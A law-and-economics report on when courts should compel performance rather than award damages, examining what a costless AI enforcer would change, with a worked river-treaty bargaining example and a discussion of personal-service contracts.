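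Even with ordinary courts, promisees' choices of remedy are hard to interpret. *Contract Remedies in Action*, Arbel's study of litigants in Israel, found that some avoided specific performance because they doubted they could enforce it, because their lawyers had reasons to prefer money, or because they no longer wanted the thing. Others sought it to send a signal or to improve their bargaining position in a renegotiation.

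### Uniqueness as missing information

Anthony Kronman's 1978 article *Specific Performance* explains in economic terms why courts order the transfer of a painting but not of a load of wheat. Almost everything has a substitute. A collector who loses one Dutch landscape might be equally happy with another and £40,000. But a judge does not know which other landscape would do, or whether the right figure is £40,000 or £400,000. For wheat, the judge can use the market price. On this account, a court that calls something unique means that it cannot learn enough about substitutes, at a reasonable cost, to set an award without a serious risk of undercompensating the promisee. Standen, in *The Fallacy of Full Compensation* (1995), likewise reads Kronman as saying that, without a market, setting a compensatory price is prohibitively expensive.

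If uniqueness is a lack of information, a better-informed court will find fewer things unique. An AI enforcer could study every auction record and the collector's past purchases, and perhaps arrive at a reliable figure. Under the adequacy rule, courts would then award damages in cases where they now order performance. On Kronman's reasoning, the technology would therefore remove one of the main grounds for ordering performance, even as it made performance easier to compel.

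But his explanation covers only part of what makes damages inadequate. When Sky Petroleum lost its supplier, there was no other petrol to buy, so more information about substitutes would not have helped. An enforcer could have calculated the profits Sky would lose when it closed, but money would not have kept the pumps running.

### Better compulsion and better compensation

Comparing perfect compulsion with damages as courts award them now would be unfair, because the enforcer could improve damages too. An enforcer that can make a government open a dam can also find that government's bank accounts, and it could collect from other debtors who hide their assets. It could also make awards more accurate. Lewinsohn-Zamir's *The Questionable Efficiency of the Efficient-Breach Doctrine* reports two experiments suggesting that courts systematically award promisees too little. To the extent that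 poor estimates cause this, the enforcer could correct it.

This symmetry especially weakens Ulen's argument. He preferred bargaining because courts are expensive, but if the enforcer can value a loss at no cost, even a short negotiation costs more than having the enforcer value the loss.

The symmetry is incomplete, though. An enforcer can find hidden money but cannot collect money that does not exist. Suppose that a dry summer without the promised water costs the downstream state $2 billion, and the upstream state can raise only $500 million. The other $1.5 billion is out of reach, but the water is behind the dam. A promisor that cannot afford to pay for its breach may still be able to perform. (With an insolvent company this can be unfair to others, since whatever it hands over to one promisee is no longer there for the remaining creditors.)

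Even with better measurement, courts would not compensate losses that the law deliberately excludes, such as anger. Standen defends this restraint. He says that American law could provide full compensation if Americans wished, including through specific performance, but doesn't because full compensation burdens society as well as defendants. He argues that damages put a price on harmful conduct while specific performance tries to prohibit it, and that the number of broken contracts and accidental injuries society should want is above zero. If he is right, the shortfall in damages does not by itself justify ordering performance. The argument seems stronger for accidents than for promises, because a driver cannot agree terms beforehand with everyone they might hit, while a seller who dislikes full liability can charge more or decline to promise.

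The most important difference between the two remedies is how much the enforcer has to know. To secure the water, it needs to read a gauge at the border. To compensate accurately for missing water, it has to work out which crops would have survived, what they would have earned, and how much the downstream government would have paid to avoid empty markets before an election. It can't rely on that government's own estimate, because the government has every reason to exaggerate. Schwartz made the same point about buyers who cannot find a substitute, whose expected gain is hard to calculate and easy to inflate.

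A superintelligent system might infer how much the promised act is worth to the promisee from private messages, grain reserves and cabinet papers. But this would intrude on the party that kept its promise, and the system would learn the lowest price at which that party would sell a release, which the party would want to keep private before a negotiation. Compelling performance instead intrudes on the promisor, which is easier to justify because the promisor is in breach. A promisee who values the act more than outsiders can observe therefore still has a reason to prefer performance, even if damages could in principle be perfect.

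### Losses that no sum makes good

In each example so far, some sum would leave the promisee as well off as performance, even if nobody can discover it. For other losses there may be no such sum. Suppose a power company promises a village not to flood its cemetery, then floods it. The villagers may be unable to say what payment would leave them no worse off, and more thought would not help, because they do not think money could replace the graves. Philosophers call such a loss incommensurable with money, meaning that the two share no scale on which one could make up for the other.

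Standen lists several objections to damages. He attributes to Cass Sunstein the objection that money is not commensurable with the harm, so that no amount could make up for the loss. He attributes to Margaret Jane Radin the related objection that damages turn personal rights and interests into commodities. Radin's objection concerns what a legal system does to a right by pricing it, and could apply even if the holder would be content with the price. Neither objection depends on how accurately a court measures anything, so an AI enforcer could not answer either one by being good at valuation.

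Outsiders cannot easily tell which losses money can't make up for, because neither accepting nor refusing payment settles the question. A bereaved family may accept damages without thinking that the money makes up for the death, and a villager who says that no sum would be enough may be waiting for a better offer. A sceptic might reply that people put prices on precious things all the time. Governments, for example, decide how much to spend on safer roads, and so in effect how much to spend to save a life. But a limited budget forces that choice on them, and it hardly follows that someone could pay the same amount for permission to kill.

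The fact that money cannot replace something supports compelling performance only where performance would save it. Once the cemetery is flooded and the graves are gone, the villagers can have only money or nothing. The promisor may also have something at stake that money cannot replace. If the company could keep its promise to one village only by flooding another village's cemetery, the argument would apply equally for and against compelling it to do so.

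### What promisees say they want

In *Can't Buy Me Love* (2013), Lewinsohn-Zamir tested whether people see money as a substitute by asking laypeople and experienced businesspeople to choose between monetary remedies and remedies in kind, such as receiving the thing they were entitled to. Both groups strongly preferred the thing, even when it was easy to value and one unit was as good as another. The businesspeople's preference is more surprising, because some scholars assume that people ordinarily see a contract as an option to perform or pay. In the same work, people preferred a settlement with an apology over a larger sum. Knobler (2012) likewise reports that most people regard breach as immoral, favour specific performance and think purely economic damages are too low.

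These findings suggest that damages equal to market value are not enough, even when that value is measured accurately. But someone who would rather have a £100 chair than £100 might still accept £120, and damages of £120 would then be enough. The experiments are therefore evidence that money awards are too small, which a well-informed enforcer could correct by adding a premium. They do not show that the losses cannot be measured in money.

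The preference also seems to depend on having a claim to the thing. *Money or Power?* describes a randomised experiment in Kenya in which 95 per cent of urban recipients preferred mobile money to electricity of similar value. Nobody had broken a promise to supply them with electricity. The comparison is rough because mobile money is unusually widespread in Kenya, which the paper treats as an outlier. But *Remedies and the Psychology of Ownership* (Rachlinski and Jourden, 1998) also found that people do not think of a right as fully theirs if only damages protect it. If so, making compelled performance the default would strengthen the preference that people cite in its favour.

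Other experiments suggest that people value the same thing more when the other party gives it willingly. Lewinsohn-Zamir (2012), in *Taking Outcomes Seriously*, found that promisees valued a promised asset less when they got it only through a court order than when the promisor handed it over voluntarily, even if someone else covered all the costs of the lawsuit. Free enforcement does not solve this problem and might make it worse, because if refusal is always futile, the promisee can no longer tell a willing promisor from a resentful one.

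People also care whether a remedy comes directly from the person who caused the harm. *The Distance Factor in Remedies* (Lewinsohn-Zamir and Ritov, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments comparing direct payments from the injurer with payments made through a third party. Participants preferred direct payment whether they took the side of the injured person or the injurer. They thought it repaired the harm better, showed more respect and did more for the relationship. An AI enforcer that quietly moved money between accounts would lose these benefits. If the same holds for acts, an enforcer that opened the dam itself would lose them too.

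How much of this carries over to states is uncertain. A state has no feelings, and the ministers who choose on its behalf may want something different from its citizens. Compensation goes to the treasury, where ministers can spend it as they like, while water goes to farmers, so a government might well prefer the money when most of its people would rather have the water. But a government that accepts cash for something its voters consider theirs may soon lose office. The preference among businesspeople suggests that commercial experience does not make people indifferent between money and the promised act, but it is weak evidence about foreign ministries. A better guide is what a state could do with the money.

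### Grain, borders, missiles and birds

If a state promises to sell its neighbour a million tonnes of wheat a year and fails to, damages usually work about as well as they do for the farmer's contract. But in a year of world shortage, other exporters may ban sales abroad, and the importing state, like Sky with petrol, then can't buy the wheat elsewhere. Compensation that arrives after people have gone hungry covers only the financial loss. Under the same treaty, money could therefore be the right remedy in most years and delivery in a few, when the exporter will least want to send the wheat.

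If a state breaks a promise to withdraw troops from a border province, the other state cannot use money compensation to buy a substitute, because no other seller can supply the province. States have sometimes sold territory, as Russia sold Alaska to the United States in 1867 for $7.2 million, but Russia agreed to that price. If damages were the only remedy for failing to withdraw, an occupying state could keep the province and pay whatever a tribunal thought it was worth. Any state rich enough to pay could then acquire territory without the other state's consent by breaking its promise to withdraw. Even an accurate valuation would not solve this problem, because the other state also loses the right to refuse to sell, and a payment it never agreed to cannot restore that right.

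Money may be the wrong remedy for breach of an arms limit even when the sum is easy to calculate. Suppose that two rivals agree to keep no more than 500 missiles each, and one of them builds 600. The obvious measure of damages is what 100 more missiles would cost the other. If it spends the money that way, the two will have 1,200 missiles between them, when the treaty allowed 1,000. This restores the balance between the rivals but defeats the purpose of the agreement, because both of them and all their neighbours are in more danger than if the first had dismantled its extra 100.

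Finally, suppose that several states promise to protect the wetlands where a rare migratory bird breeds, and one of them drains its share. The other governments may lose a little tourist income, but nearly all of the loss falls on the birds themselves and on people who care about them but have no claim under the treaty, including people not yet born. Even a precise total of the governments' own losses would therefore be small. If the bird dies out, compelling the state to perform can't bring it back either, so the enforcer would have to act before the draining starts.

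Ordinary contracts can also involve losses to outsiders. When the Sheffield supermarket closed, Co-operative Insurance could not recover what the other shops in the centre lost. Better measurement would not have changed that, because the losses belonged to those shops. Performance avoids this problem because an open supermarket brings customers to every shop, just as a full river reaches every farm.

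But performance helps outsiders only as long as the promisee insists on it. The downstream government could sell a release for $1 billion, letting its neighbour keep the water and leaving its own farmers with dry fields. The governments in the bird treaty could all agree to stop protecting the wetlands. To protect the farmers or the bird, the law would have to make the right inalienable, meaning that its holder may not sell it. But an enforcer that refused to honour a release would be preventing the parties from changing their agreement, rather than holding them to it.

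## Performance that costs more than it is worth

The power to sell a release also protects both states from waste. Over thirty years there will probably be summers when the water is worth more to the upstream state than to its neighbour. If an enforcer sends it over the border anyway, the two states together lose the difference. This is the main economic argument against compelled performance, and it still applies when enforcement is free, because it concerns the cost of performance. How much the states would lose depends largely on whether they can bargain.

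### A dry summer in numbers

Suppose that in one dry summer the water would save crops and generate power worth $200 million in the upstream state, so sending it away costs that much. Downstream, where some rain has fallen, the water is worth $120 million. (The figures for the river below are all in millions of dollars.)

If damages are 120, the upstream state keeps the water, pays 120 and is 80 better off than if it had performed. The downstream state is as well off as if the water had arrived. This is an efficient breach, meaning one that leaves the promisor better off even after it has fully compensated the promisee. If the enforcer compels the release and the states cannot bargain, the downstream state gets water worth 120 to it, but the upstream state gives up 200 to provide it, which wastes 80.

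Bargaining can prevent that waste. The downstream state would accept any sum above 120 instead of the water, and the upstream state would pay any sum below 200 to keep it. If they agree on 160, each is 40 better off than if the water had been delivered.

| Remedy | Where the water goes | Upstream state gets | Downstream state gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damages of 120 | Stays upstream | 80 | 120 | 200 |
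| Compelled release, no bargaining | Crosses the border | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| Compelled release, bought out for 160 | Stays upstream | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The water stays upstream under damages, and also under compulsion if the parties can bargain. The Coase theorem, named after the economist Ronald Coase, explains why. Kaplow and the economist Steven Shavell state in their reply, *Do liability rules facilitate bargaining?*, that when bargaining works perfectly, the result is efficient whatever the legal rule. The remedy then changes only who gains.

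Damages lead to the right choice only if the sum is right. Brooks illustrates this with a car sale in *The Efficient Performance Hypothesis*. A buyer pays $12,000 in advance for a car that is worth $15,000 to them, and a rival then offers the seller more. If the seller only had to refund the price, a rival offering $13,000 would get the car, even though the first buyer values it more. A seller who had to pay the first buyer $15,000 would turn down $13,000 but accept $20,000.

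### When only the downstream state knows its value

So far both states have known both figures. Suppose now that everyone knows the water is worth 200 upstream, but only the downstream state knows what it is worth downstream. The upstream state knows only that the value lies between 0 and 200, with every value equally likely. The upstream state can make one offer to buy its way out of releasing the water. Unless that offer is accepted, the enforcer will compel the release.

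The downstream state accepts an offer of p if the water is worth less than p to it, which happens with probability p/200. The upstream state gains 200 − p from an accepted offer, so its expected gain is p(200 − p)/200, which is highest when p is 100. An offer of 100 succeeds half the time and gains the upstream state 100 when it does, for an average of 50. An offer of 150 would succeed three times in four but gain it only 50 each time it succeeded, for an average of 37.5.

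The downstream state refuses an offer of 100 whenever the water is worth more than that to it. In those cases the water is worth 150 on average, so sending it wastes 50 on average. This happens half the time, so the expected waste is 25. Without bargaining, the expected waste would be 100, so even one self-interested offer prevents three-quarters of it.

A tribunal that cannot discover the true value might instead award the average, 100. The upstream state would pay and keep the water, which is efficient because the water is worth 200 upstream and never more than that downstream. But a downstream state that values the water at 180 would be left 80 short. If the tribunal has misjudged the range and the true downstream value is 260, the upstream state would still pay 100 and keep the water, leaving the two states together 60 worse off than if it had released the water.

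The downstream state could prevent that breach by paying for the release. As Kaplow points out, when damages are too low, victims will pay injurers to stop if stopping is efficient. Here any payment between 100 and 160 would leave both states better off, but the downstream state would pay a second time for water it had already bought.

An exact award avoids both errors. If the water is worth 180 downstream, the upstream state pays 180 and keeps the water. If it is worth 260, the upstream state would rather open the gates than pay 260. An enforcer that could always find the exact award would never need to compel a release to avoid waste.

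Kaplow and Shavell (1996) argued in *Property Rules Versus Liability Rules* that liability rules are better than property rules for some important kinds of harm, such as pollution, even when courts have only limited information about how much harm occurs. In the earlier reply, they said that damages equal to average harm do better than a property rule if the parties cannot bargain at all. They thought damages would tend to stay ahead by less if bargaining were possible but imperfect, though they called this "only a guess". In their invented example, welfare without bargaining is 90 under damages and 70 under a property rule, and perfect bargaining would raise both to 100. Bargaining that succeeds half the time would therefore raise them to 95 and 85.

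The river example shows how much the comparison depends on the range of values. If the water may be worth anything from 0 to 300 downstream, the average award is 150, and the upstream state always pays it and keeps the water. This is wasteful in the third of cases where the value exceeds 200, and the expected waste is about 17. Compelled release with a single offer of 100 also wastes about 17, because the downstream state refuses whenever its value is between 100 and 200. Damages do better again if the upstream state can offer to send the water for a price instead of paying them. Its best price is 100, and the expected waste falls to about 4. In general, an average award becomes riskier the more often the promisee's value exceeds the promisor's cost.

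Kaplow and Shavell also tried to explain why the law uses property rules to stop people from taking each other's possessions. Their conclusion about pollution may not carry over to a promise of water that the downstream state has already paid for, because such a promise resembles a possession at least as much as it resembles protection from a neighbour's smoke.

### Why no bargaining procedure is perfect

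A single take-it-or-leave-it offer is a crude way to bargain. In the example with values from 0 to 200, a treaty that fixed the release price at 200 would always produce a deal, because the downstream state never values the water above that. But the upstream state would gain nothing from that deal, so it would never propose it. The waste of 25 arises because the upstream state tries to get a lower price.

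Changing the procedure is not enough if each side's valuation is secret. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, considered one buyer and one seller of a single object, each of whom knows only their own valuation. They proved that if the ranges of possible valuations overlap, no procedure can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does, unless an outsider subsidises it. The result assumes that each side acts in its own interest and can refuse to take part. The buyer has a reason to understate the object's value and the seller to overstate it, and a procedure that made honesty worthwhile for both would pay out more than it took in.

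In the river treaty, the downstream state holds the right to the water, so it is the seller, and the upstream state is the buyer of a release. Suppose that each state's value may be anything from 0 to 200. They might each name a price at the same time and, if the upstream state's price is higher, settle on the midpoint. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no other procedure would do better on average in this case. Yet the states reach a deal only if the upstream state's value is at least 50 higher. If the water is worth 60 downstream and 100 upstream, the downstream state will ask for 90, the upstream state will offer about 83, and they will lose a deal that would have gained them 40 in total.

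The deals that fail are the ones that would gain the states the least, so the states still get about 84 per cent of what perfect bargaining would bring them. To guarantee every worthwhile deal, an outsider would have to put in about 33 each summer, as much as the deals would gain the states on average.

The theorem has exceptions. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that efficient deals are possible if the parties are sufficiently averse to risk, or if gaining or losing money has a large enough effect on what they want. Fixing the price beforehand also helps, but only to a limited extent. Segal-Halevi and Hassidim (2017), in *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices*, explain that with one unit and a price set from outside, honest bargaining can produce every sale that both sides would accept at that price, but they show that the impossibility returns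 with several units. States bargaining over how much of the water to release, rather than whether to release all of it, are dealing in several units.

An AI enforcer could make a further exception possible. Myerson and Satterthwaite describe earlier work by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, who found bargaining procedures that are efficient and need no subsidy. But a party that already knows its own value may expect to do worse by taking part than by staying out, and so will walk away if it can. Two states could adopt such a procedure when they sign the treaty, before either knows how much it will value the water in a given summer, and the enforcer could hold them to it. Free enforcement would then reduce waste, but the downstream state might sometimes have to give up the water for less than it was worth to it, so it would no longer have the full protection of a property rule.

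### People who will not bargain

These models assume that people try to make a deal whenever they expect to gain from it. The legal scholar Ward Farnsworth tested that assumption in a 1999 article on twenty nuisance cases, which are disputes between neighbours about things like noise and smells. None of the parties bargained after the court decided who held the right. Their lawyers said the parties would not have bargained if the other side had won, either. Farnsworth attributed this to acrimony and to people's reluctance to treat such rights as things to buy and sell.

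Twenty cases is a small sample, and the lawyers were guessing about what would have happened. Perhaps the courts had given each right to whoever valued it most, which would have left nothing to bargain over. The lack of bargaining may also be hard to interpret as waste. A neighbour who refuses £50,000 to put up with a noisy factory may be spiteful, or may want quiet more than the money. Arbel likewise found that some Israeli litigants resisted turning their judgments into something they could sell.

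The default remedy may affect whether people bargain. In the breach-of-contract experiment in *How Law Frames Moral Intuitions*, Depoorter and Tontrup found that people's moral judgments and willingness to bargain depended strongly on whether specific performance was the default. When it was, people tended to think about breach in terms of duty rather than consequences, which probably makes a release harder to negotiate. If so, making compelled performance the default would discourage the bargaining needed to avoid wasteful performance.

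But damages don't guarantee efficient breach either. The three experimental surveys in *Are all contractual obligations created equal?* found that people's decisions to perform depend on moral commitments and social norms as well as the price of breach. A promisor who thinks breach is wrong may perform at a loss of 200 to provide something worth 120, though a court would have let them pay damages instead. Other promisors perform because they misunderstand the law. The experiments in *Expecting Specific Performance* (2023) found that many people assume a court would order performance, and that they become more interested in efficient breach once they know a court might award damages.

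Nuisance disputes are in some respects poor evidence of how states behave. Governments employ professional negotiators and usually have other business with each other, and they have sometimes paid to avoid complying with trade rulings. But acrimony between governments can last for generations, and a minister who sells the nation's water in a dry year has to explain the sale to farmers who will receive none of the money.

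### Would AI negotiators always reach a deal?

If AI systems negotiated for both states, they could draft and compare thousands of possible releases before the July date, and they need not hold grudges. That would make bargaining easier and perhaps reduce some of the hostility Farnsworth described. It would not remove the problem Myerson and Satterthwaite identified, because their theorem already assumes that negotiators make no mistakes. A more capable negotiator would be better at working out how far to understate its value.

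AI might even increase the waste. In the single-offer example, the upstream state has to persuade its neighbour that its offer of 100 is final. A human minister who says so may give way a week later, and the downstream state may hold out in the expectation of a better offer. An AI negotiator that could bind itself never to raise an offer would be more believable, so more deals would fail.

AI could help more by letting states prove what they say. Suppose an inspector that both sides trust could certify what the water is worth downstream without disclosing the evidence. A state that values it at 180 would want the certificate, because it could then ask for something between 180 and 200. The upstream state would infer a lower value from a missing certificate and reduce its offer. States with values around 90 would then want certificates too, and so on down the range, until almost every value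 was known and few worthwhile deals failed for lack of information.

This requires the government to have a single value to certify, but its agriculture and finance ministers may disagree about what the water is worth. It also gives compulsion no special advantage, because an enforcer that could verify the value could award exact damages. And it would not help if a government told its negotiator never to sell the water. If that instruction reflects what the water means to the country, refusing to bargain wastes nothing, because the water is worth more than the assumed 120.

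### Producing, conveying and preparing

The risk of waste is greater for some promises than for others. Shavell (2005), in *Specific Performance versus Damages for Breach of Contract*, argues that the remedy the parties would prefer depends on whether the contract is to produce something or to convey property. Production may cost far more than expected, so the parties would tend to prefer damages. If the property already exists, production costs cannot rise, and the parties would often favour specific performance. According to Dagan and Heller (2023), in *Specific Performance*, French contract law makes a similar distinction, which Shavell supports.

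If a seller of existing property receives a better offer after agreeing to sell, compelling the sale wastes little, because the first buyer can resell the property to whoever made the offer. For example, a collector who gets a painting under a court order can sell it the next day.

A treaty promise to hand over an island is a contract to convey, and a promise to build a railway across a mountain range is a contract to produce. The river treaty has features of both. The water exists once it is in the reservoir, but the upstream state has to store it through the winter, at a cost that varies with the weather. Unlike the collector, who can sell the painting after receiving it, the downstream state can't sell the water back once it has run downhill. The states therefore have to bargain before the release, and an enforcer that acts within minutes may prevent a deal that would have avoided the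 waste. If the crops can wait, it might be better for the enforcer to give notice and allow the states a few days to negotiate.

The remedy also affects how the promisee prepares. Suppose the downstream state can maintain a canal network that costs 10 a year and makes the water worth 16 more whenever it arrives. If the water ought to stay upstream in half of all summers, the canals add an average of 8 a year, which is less than they cost. But full damages would also pay the downstream state the extra 16 in summers when the water stays upstream, so it would maintain the canals anyway. Compelled performance has the same effect, because the downstream state will not sell a release for less than the water is worth to it with the canals.

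Promisees may also prepare too little. If the treaty leaves extra water to later negotiation, the upstream state can wait until the canals exist and then charge more for the water, capturing some of the canals' benefit. Economists call this holdup, and a downstream government that expects it may not build the canals.

Edlin and Reichelstein (1996) compared specific performance and expectation damages with both problems in mind. They found that a fixed-price contract whose terms do not change with circumstances can often give the parties the right incentive to invest. It balances situations in which an investor gets too little of the benefit against those in which breach compensates the investor too generously. They concluded that overinvestment comes from the particular contracts earlier writers had considered and is not inherent in legal remedies. The effect on preparation is therefore more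 a reason to draft the treaty carefully than to prefer either remedy.

### A promise to perform, or to perform or pay

Efficiency does not determine who should get the 80. Many people also object that a promisor has no right to choose between keeping a promise and paying for breaking it. The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes gave the best-known statement of the economic view in 1897, when he wrote that the duty to keep a contract is a prediction that you must pay damages if you do not keep it. As Brooks notes, Holmes was describing how the law looks to a bad man who cares only about the consequences to himself.

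*To Perform or Pay Damages* (Klass, 2012) discusses two well-known positions in this dispute. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argues that, whatever contract law is for, its rules should not depart too far from morality, because a large gap could degrade a society's moral culture. A promise is supposed to bind the promisor even when a better opportunity appears, and a law that treats breaking it for a fee as acceptable may lead people to think promises matter less. Depoorter and Tontrup's experiment gives her worry some support, since it suggests that remedies influence moral judgments. The same finding makes it harder to defend a remedy by appealing to popular moral views, because the remedy may have helped to form them.

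Daniel Markovits and Alan Schwartz reply that critics like Shiffrin misunderstand what the parties promised. On their view, a contract between sophisticated parties that says "A shall deliver" means that A shall deliver or pay the promisee what delivery would have been worth. If A pays, A has kept that promise, and a court that awards expectation damages is ordering A to perform it.

They read contracts this way because promisees get a lower price in return. Suppose a summer like the one in the example comes once in ten years. Under compelled performance the downstream state sells a release for 160, which is 40 more than it would get in damages, or 4 a year on average. An upstream state that foresees this will ask for about 4 more a year when it signs the treaty. If the downstream state pays the lower price instead, it can hardly complain later that it gets only damages. Markovits and Schwartz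 add that damages save the cost of negotiating releases, so both parties should prefer them.

Their argument assumes a competitive market, but only one upstream state controls the dam, and nothing guarantees that it will pass on the saving. AI negotiators would also reduce the cost of negotiating releases. More basically, Klass argues that businesses know how to write contracts that let one side perform or pay, and often do, so it is odd to find the same meaning in contracts that don't say so. Even if such a promise would have been wise, that is not evidence that the parties made it.

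Klass also shows that the Markovits and Schwartz model supports damages and an order to perform equally well, if the promisor can cancel the order by paying a price that protects the promisee. He suggests that courts might prefer damages because making people pay is cheaper than making them act, but that reason disappears when enforcement is free. An enforcer could order the release and let the upstream state cancel the order by paying 120, with the same result as damages.

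Brooks agrees that some promises are not worth performing, but thinks the promisee should decide. After a breach, the promisee would choose between performance and a payment equal to what performance would cost the promisor. In the dry summer, the downstream state would take a payment of 200 over water worth 120. If the water were worth 260, it would take the water. The result is as efficient as under exact damages, but the whole gain of 80 goes to the party that kept its promise. Schwartz's earlier proposal, a choice between performance and expectation damages, does not automatically produce the efficient result. The downstream state would get 120 either way, so it would have no reason to spare its neighbour a cost of 200.

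*A Critique of the Efficient Performance Hypothesis* (2007) replies that the downstream state would have a reason, because it could use its right to performance to bargain for part of the 80. It also objects that Brooks's rule is hard to apply, because the promisee would have to prove both what the promisor gained from performing and what the promisor could have gained from its best alternative, without access to either figure.

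An AI enforcer would make this second objection much weaker. To apply Brooks's rule, it would need to know what the water is worth upstream, so it would examine the records of the state that broke its promise and could leave its neighbour's secrets alone. If enforcement is free, the rule deserves more attention than ordinary courts have given it. However, an upstream state that loses the whole gain still has no reason to look for better uses for the water. Brooks says that changing the sum can correct this. For example, the upstream state might pay 190 instead of 200, though this would cause a little waste when the two states' values are close.

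The *Critique* also disputes the moral argument for compulsion, because even if breach is wrong, it does not follow that the law should prevent it. The parties may want a moral duty to perform and a legal duty only to pay, because they expect that to work better than making everything legally binding. Dagan and Heller go further, defending damages on moral grounds. They argue that a promise commits the promisor's future self, who may have changed their mind, and that paying damages burdens that person less than performing. They would still allow specific performance where money cannot prevent serious disruption to the promisee's plans.

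For an enforcer whose mandate is to make parties do what they agreed, much of this depends on what the states meant in the treaty. If they meant "release the water or pay", insisting on the water compels something nobody promised, whereas accepting payment under a treaty that meant "release the water" lets the upstream state change the agreement. States that want the option to pay can add a sentence saying so, and they would have a reason to add it if the enforcer compelled performance by default.

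### Disproportion in French and German law

Even legal systems that treat performance as the normal remedy excuse it when the burden is too great. The French Article 1221 makes an exception for manifest disproportion. Similarly, section 275(2) of the German Civil Code lets a promisor refuse to perform if the expense and effort would be grossly disproportionate to the promisee's interest, taking into account the content of the obligation and good faith. The more responsible the promisor is for the obstacle, the more effort they are expected to make. In the usual textbook example, a ring falls into a lake after its owner has agreed to sell it. The seller could recover it by draining the lake, but the law does not require that.

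Neither rule would clearly excuse the upstream state in the dry summer. The cost of 200 is less than twice the benefit of 120, which is hardly a gross or manifest disproportion, and a court might not count crops the upstream state could have grown as an expense. The French requirement of good faith would also be a problem for a government that kept the gates shut to put the water to a more profitable use. These rules deal with extreme cases and leave ordinary inefficiency to bargaining. If the gates had jammed and the upstream state could release water worth 120 only by demolishing a dam worth 5,000, it could refuse.

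Bargaining is also most likely to be unfair in the extreme cases. If the enforcer would otherwise order the demolition, the downstream state could demand almost 5,000 for a release, although the water is worth only 120 to it. Lord Hoffmann had a similar worry about the landlord of the Sheffield supermarket. A disproportion rule stops the promisee from threatening to insist on performance and leaves it with money instead, provided the promisor is liable for the loss. Since the threat depends on what performance costs, it would be greater with a perfect enforcer than with a court the promisor might hope to defy.

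To apply such a rule, the enforcer has to estimate what performance is worth to the promisee, not just read the gauge at the border. But a rough estimate is usually enough. For example, valuing the water at 180 instead of 100 would greatly change an award of damages, but it wouldn't change the decision whether to demolish the dam.

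## Compelling persons and compelling states

This report has so far treated the cost of performance as a sum of money, such as the value of the crops the upstream state could have grown, but a person forced to work loses more than money. Courts in both common-law and civil-law countries refuse to order employees to do their jobs, even where damages would be plainly inadequate, and most scholars who favour specific performance elsewhere accept this exception. If the reason is the burden on the worker rather than the trouble to the court, it still applies when enforcement is free. It is less clear whether the same reason protects states, because a state is not itself a person who can be forced to work, but it relies on people to keep its promises.

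### Why courts do not order people to work

The exception covers personal services, meaning work that a particular person has promised to do, such as acting, teaching or running a company. The most familiar reason for it is that an order to work looks like forced labour. The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, adopted in 1865, bans slavery and "involuntary servitude" except as punishment for a crime, and American lawyers often assume that ordering someone to perform an employment contract would violate it. In England, Fry LJ warned courts in *De Francesco v Barnum* (1890) against turning contracts of service into contracts of slavery.

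The contract in that case was harsh whatever the remedy. According to Legum's *Brief of De Francesco v Barnum*, a child had agreed to serve a stage-dancing teacher for seven years. The teacher paid only for work he provided, had no duty to provide any, and could end the agreement, but the child could not. The court held the contract invalid, so the result did not depend on Fry LJ's view of remedies.

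*The Case for Specific Performance of Personal Service Contracts* (Krawiec and Oman, 2025) traces the rule against ordering people to perform such contracts to English equity courts of the early nineteenth century, which adopted it for practical reasons such as the difficulty of monitoring the work. American courts followed before the Civil War, and began to mention involuntary servitude only after the Thirteenth Amendment passed. The Supreme Court has never decided whether an order to perform a service contract would violate the amendment. The forced labour it has condemned involved private violence, work imposed for debt, or criminal laws used as a pretext for obtaining labour.

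Krawiec and Oman argue that "involuntary servitude" already had a fairly settled meaning in 1865. Several northern states had used the phrase in their constitutions, and slaveholders who moved there tried to keep their workers through long contracts. Under the constitutions and court decisions, whether a contract counted as involuntary servitude depended on the worker's free consent, the employer's use of violence, the length of the contract and the fairness of the pay. A well-paid contract for one year would not count. But *In re Clark*, an 1821 Indiana decision they cite, seems less favourable to them. The court said that servitude produced by coercion, including coercion by the law, "would not be considered voluntary either in fact or in law". On that view, a worker's consent at signing does not make the work voluntary once the worker wants to leave.

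The other traditional objection is that people forced to work may work badly, and bad work is especially hard to prove when the worker is a singer. The first *Restatement of Contracts*, an influential American summary of the law from 1932, mentioned this difficulty. It also described keeping people together after confidence and loyalty had gone as undesirable.

### Forbidding work elsewhere

Courts sometimes forbid a person to work for anyone else. According to e-lawresources' summary of *Lumley v Wagner* (1852), the singer Johanna Wagner had agreed to sing for Benjamin Lumley but received a better offer from Covent Garden. Lord St Leonards could not order her to sing for Lumley, but he granted an injunction stopping her from singing at Covent Garden. He said that where a court could not order performance, it could still bind people's consciences "to a true and literal performance of their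 agreements".

How much pressure this puts on someone depends on what else they can live on. Wagner could probably have earned a modest living outside music. In 1900 an Illinois judge, Dunne, objected to such injunctions against an employee without means, because "Work for me or nobody" amounts to telling him to work or starve. In *Warner Brothers Pictures v Nelson* (1936), an English judge forbade the film star Bette Davis to act for anyone else, but only for three of the nearly six years left on her contract. The modern American rule is to refuse an injunction that would probably force the employee back into an undesirable personal relationship or leave them with no other reasonable way to make a living.

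The injunction may achieve little against rich people. Krawiec and Oman give the example of Rick Barry, a basketball player who left the San Francisco Warriors for a rival team in 1967. A court forbade him to play for the rival, and he sat out the season. The trial court found that the Warriors' gate receipts were about $346,000 and would have been about $750,000 if he had played, but it awarded no damages.

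In a simplified version of the case, they suppose that playing for the Warriors costs Barry $400 and is worth $500 to the team, while sitting out under the injunction costs him $300. He would rather sit out, so the Warriors have to offer him at least another $100 to do what he has already promised. An order to play would remove that bargaining power.

### The promisor's later self

Dagan and Heller, who defend damages as a protection for the promisor's future self, offer a detailed account of what is wrong with compelling a person. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

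1. The law enforces contracts because they help people direct their own lives. People who can rely on others' promises can make plans that they could not carry out alone.
2. Others will rely on them in return only if they can bind the people they will be next year.
3. Directing one's own life also includes changing course, so the present self's authority over the future self has limits, and the law must justify enforcing it.
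4. Damages take some of the future self's resources, but specific performance dictates what that person does. This is a difference in kind, even when performing would cost less than paying.
5. If money lets the promisee carry on with much the same plan, nothing justifies the heavier burden.

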